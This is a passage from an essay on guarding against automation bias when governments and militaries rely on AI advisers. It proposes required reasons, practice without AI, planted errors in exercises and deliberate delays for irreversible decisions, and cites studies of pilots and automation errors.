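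Institutions can also **require people to give reasons for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing**. Thomas Smith argues that a judge must adopt a machine's analysis, not merely sign it, and the same standard would suit a minister. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose "narrative audits", in which commanders record their reasoning so that others can examine it. There is some experimental support from a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs in later research make people verify the output independently.

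Officials could get around a rule requiring written reasons by having a language model write them, so a written justification is no longer decent evidence that somebody thought about the decision. Answers given in person, without the system, would be harder to fake. For example, officials could be asked what evidence would have led them to refuse.

**Practice without AI** protects skill directly, and a study of airline pilots suggests which skills need it most. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with thinking tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. A staff exercise should therefore make people work out what the enemy wants and which options are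 missing, not just show that they can draw maps by hand.

Exercises can also contain planted mistakes. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A government could do the same with its adviser in simulated crises, by removing a key constraint or inserting a forged report. It could then count how many bad recommendations its ministers caught, which is rarely possible in a real crisis. The count would probably overstate how well ministers normally do, because they will look harder than usual if they know they are in an exercise.

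**Slower procedures for irreversible choices** give people time to use whatever judgement they have. Suppose delaying a cabinet's decision by a day does 1 unit of harm and has a 3% chance of exposing a serious error in the plan. If the error would do 100 units of harm, as in a war the cabinet can't call back, the expected benefit of the delay is 3 units, so the cabinet should wait. If the error would do only 10 units of harm, because the cabinet could reverse the decision next week, the expected benefit is 0.3 units and the cabinet should act. Summers recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgements should stay human, before the systems are fully in place. That is also the time to decide which choices deserve a delay, since a minister who asks for one during a crisis may look weak.

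There is little direct evidence that delay helps. The Carnegie simulation suggests that leaders will use extra time to question AI, but not that they decide better as a result. A rival who knows about a compulsory pause can also act during it. And at Minab, the military had years to notice the school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". A waiting period will achieve little unless somebody has the job of looking for new evidence during it and the authority to stop the decision.
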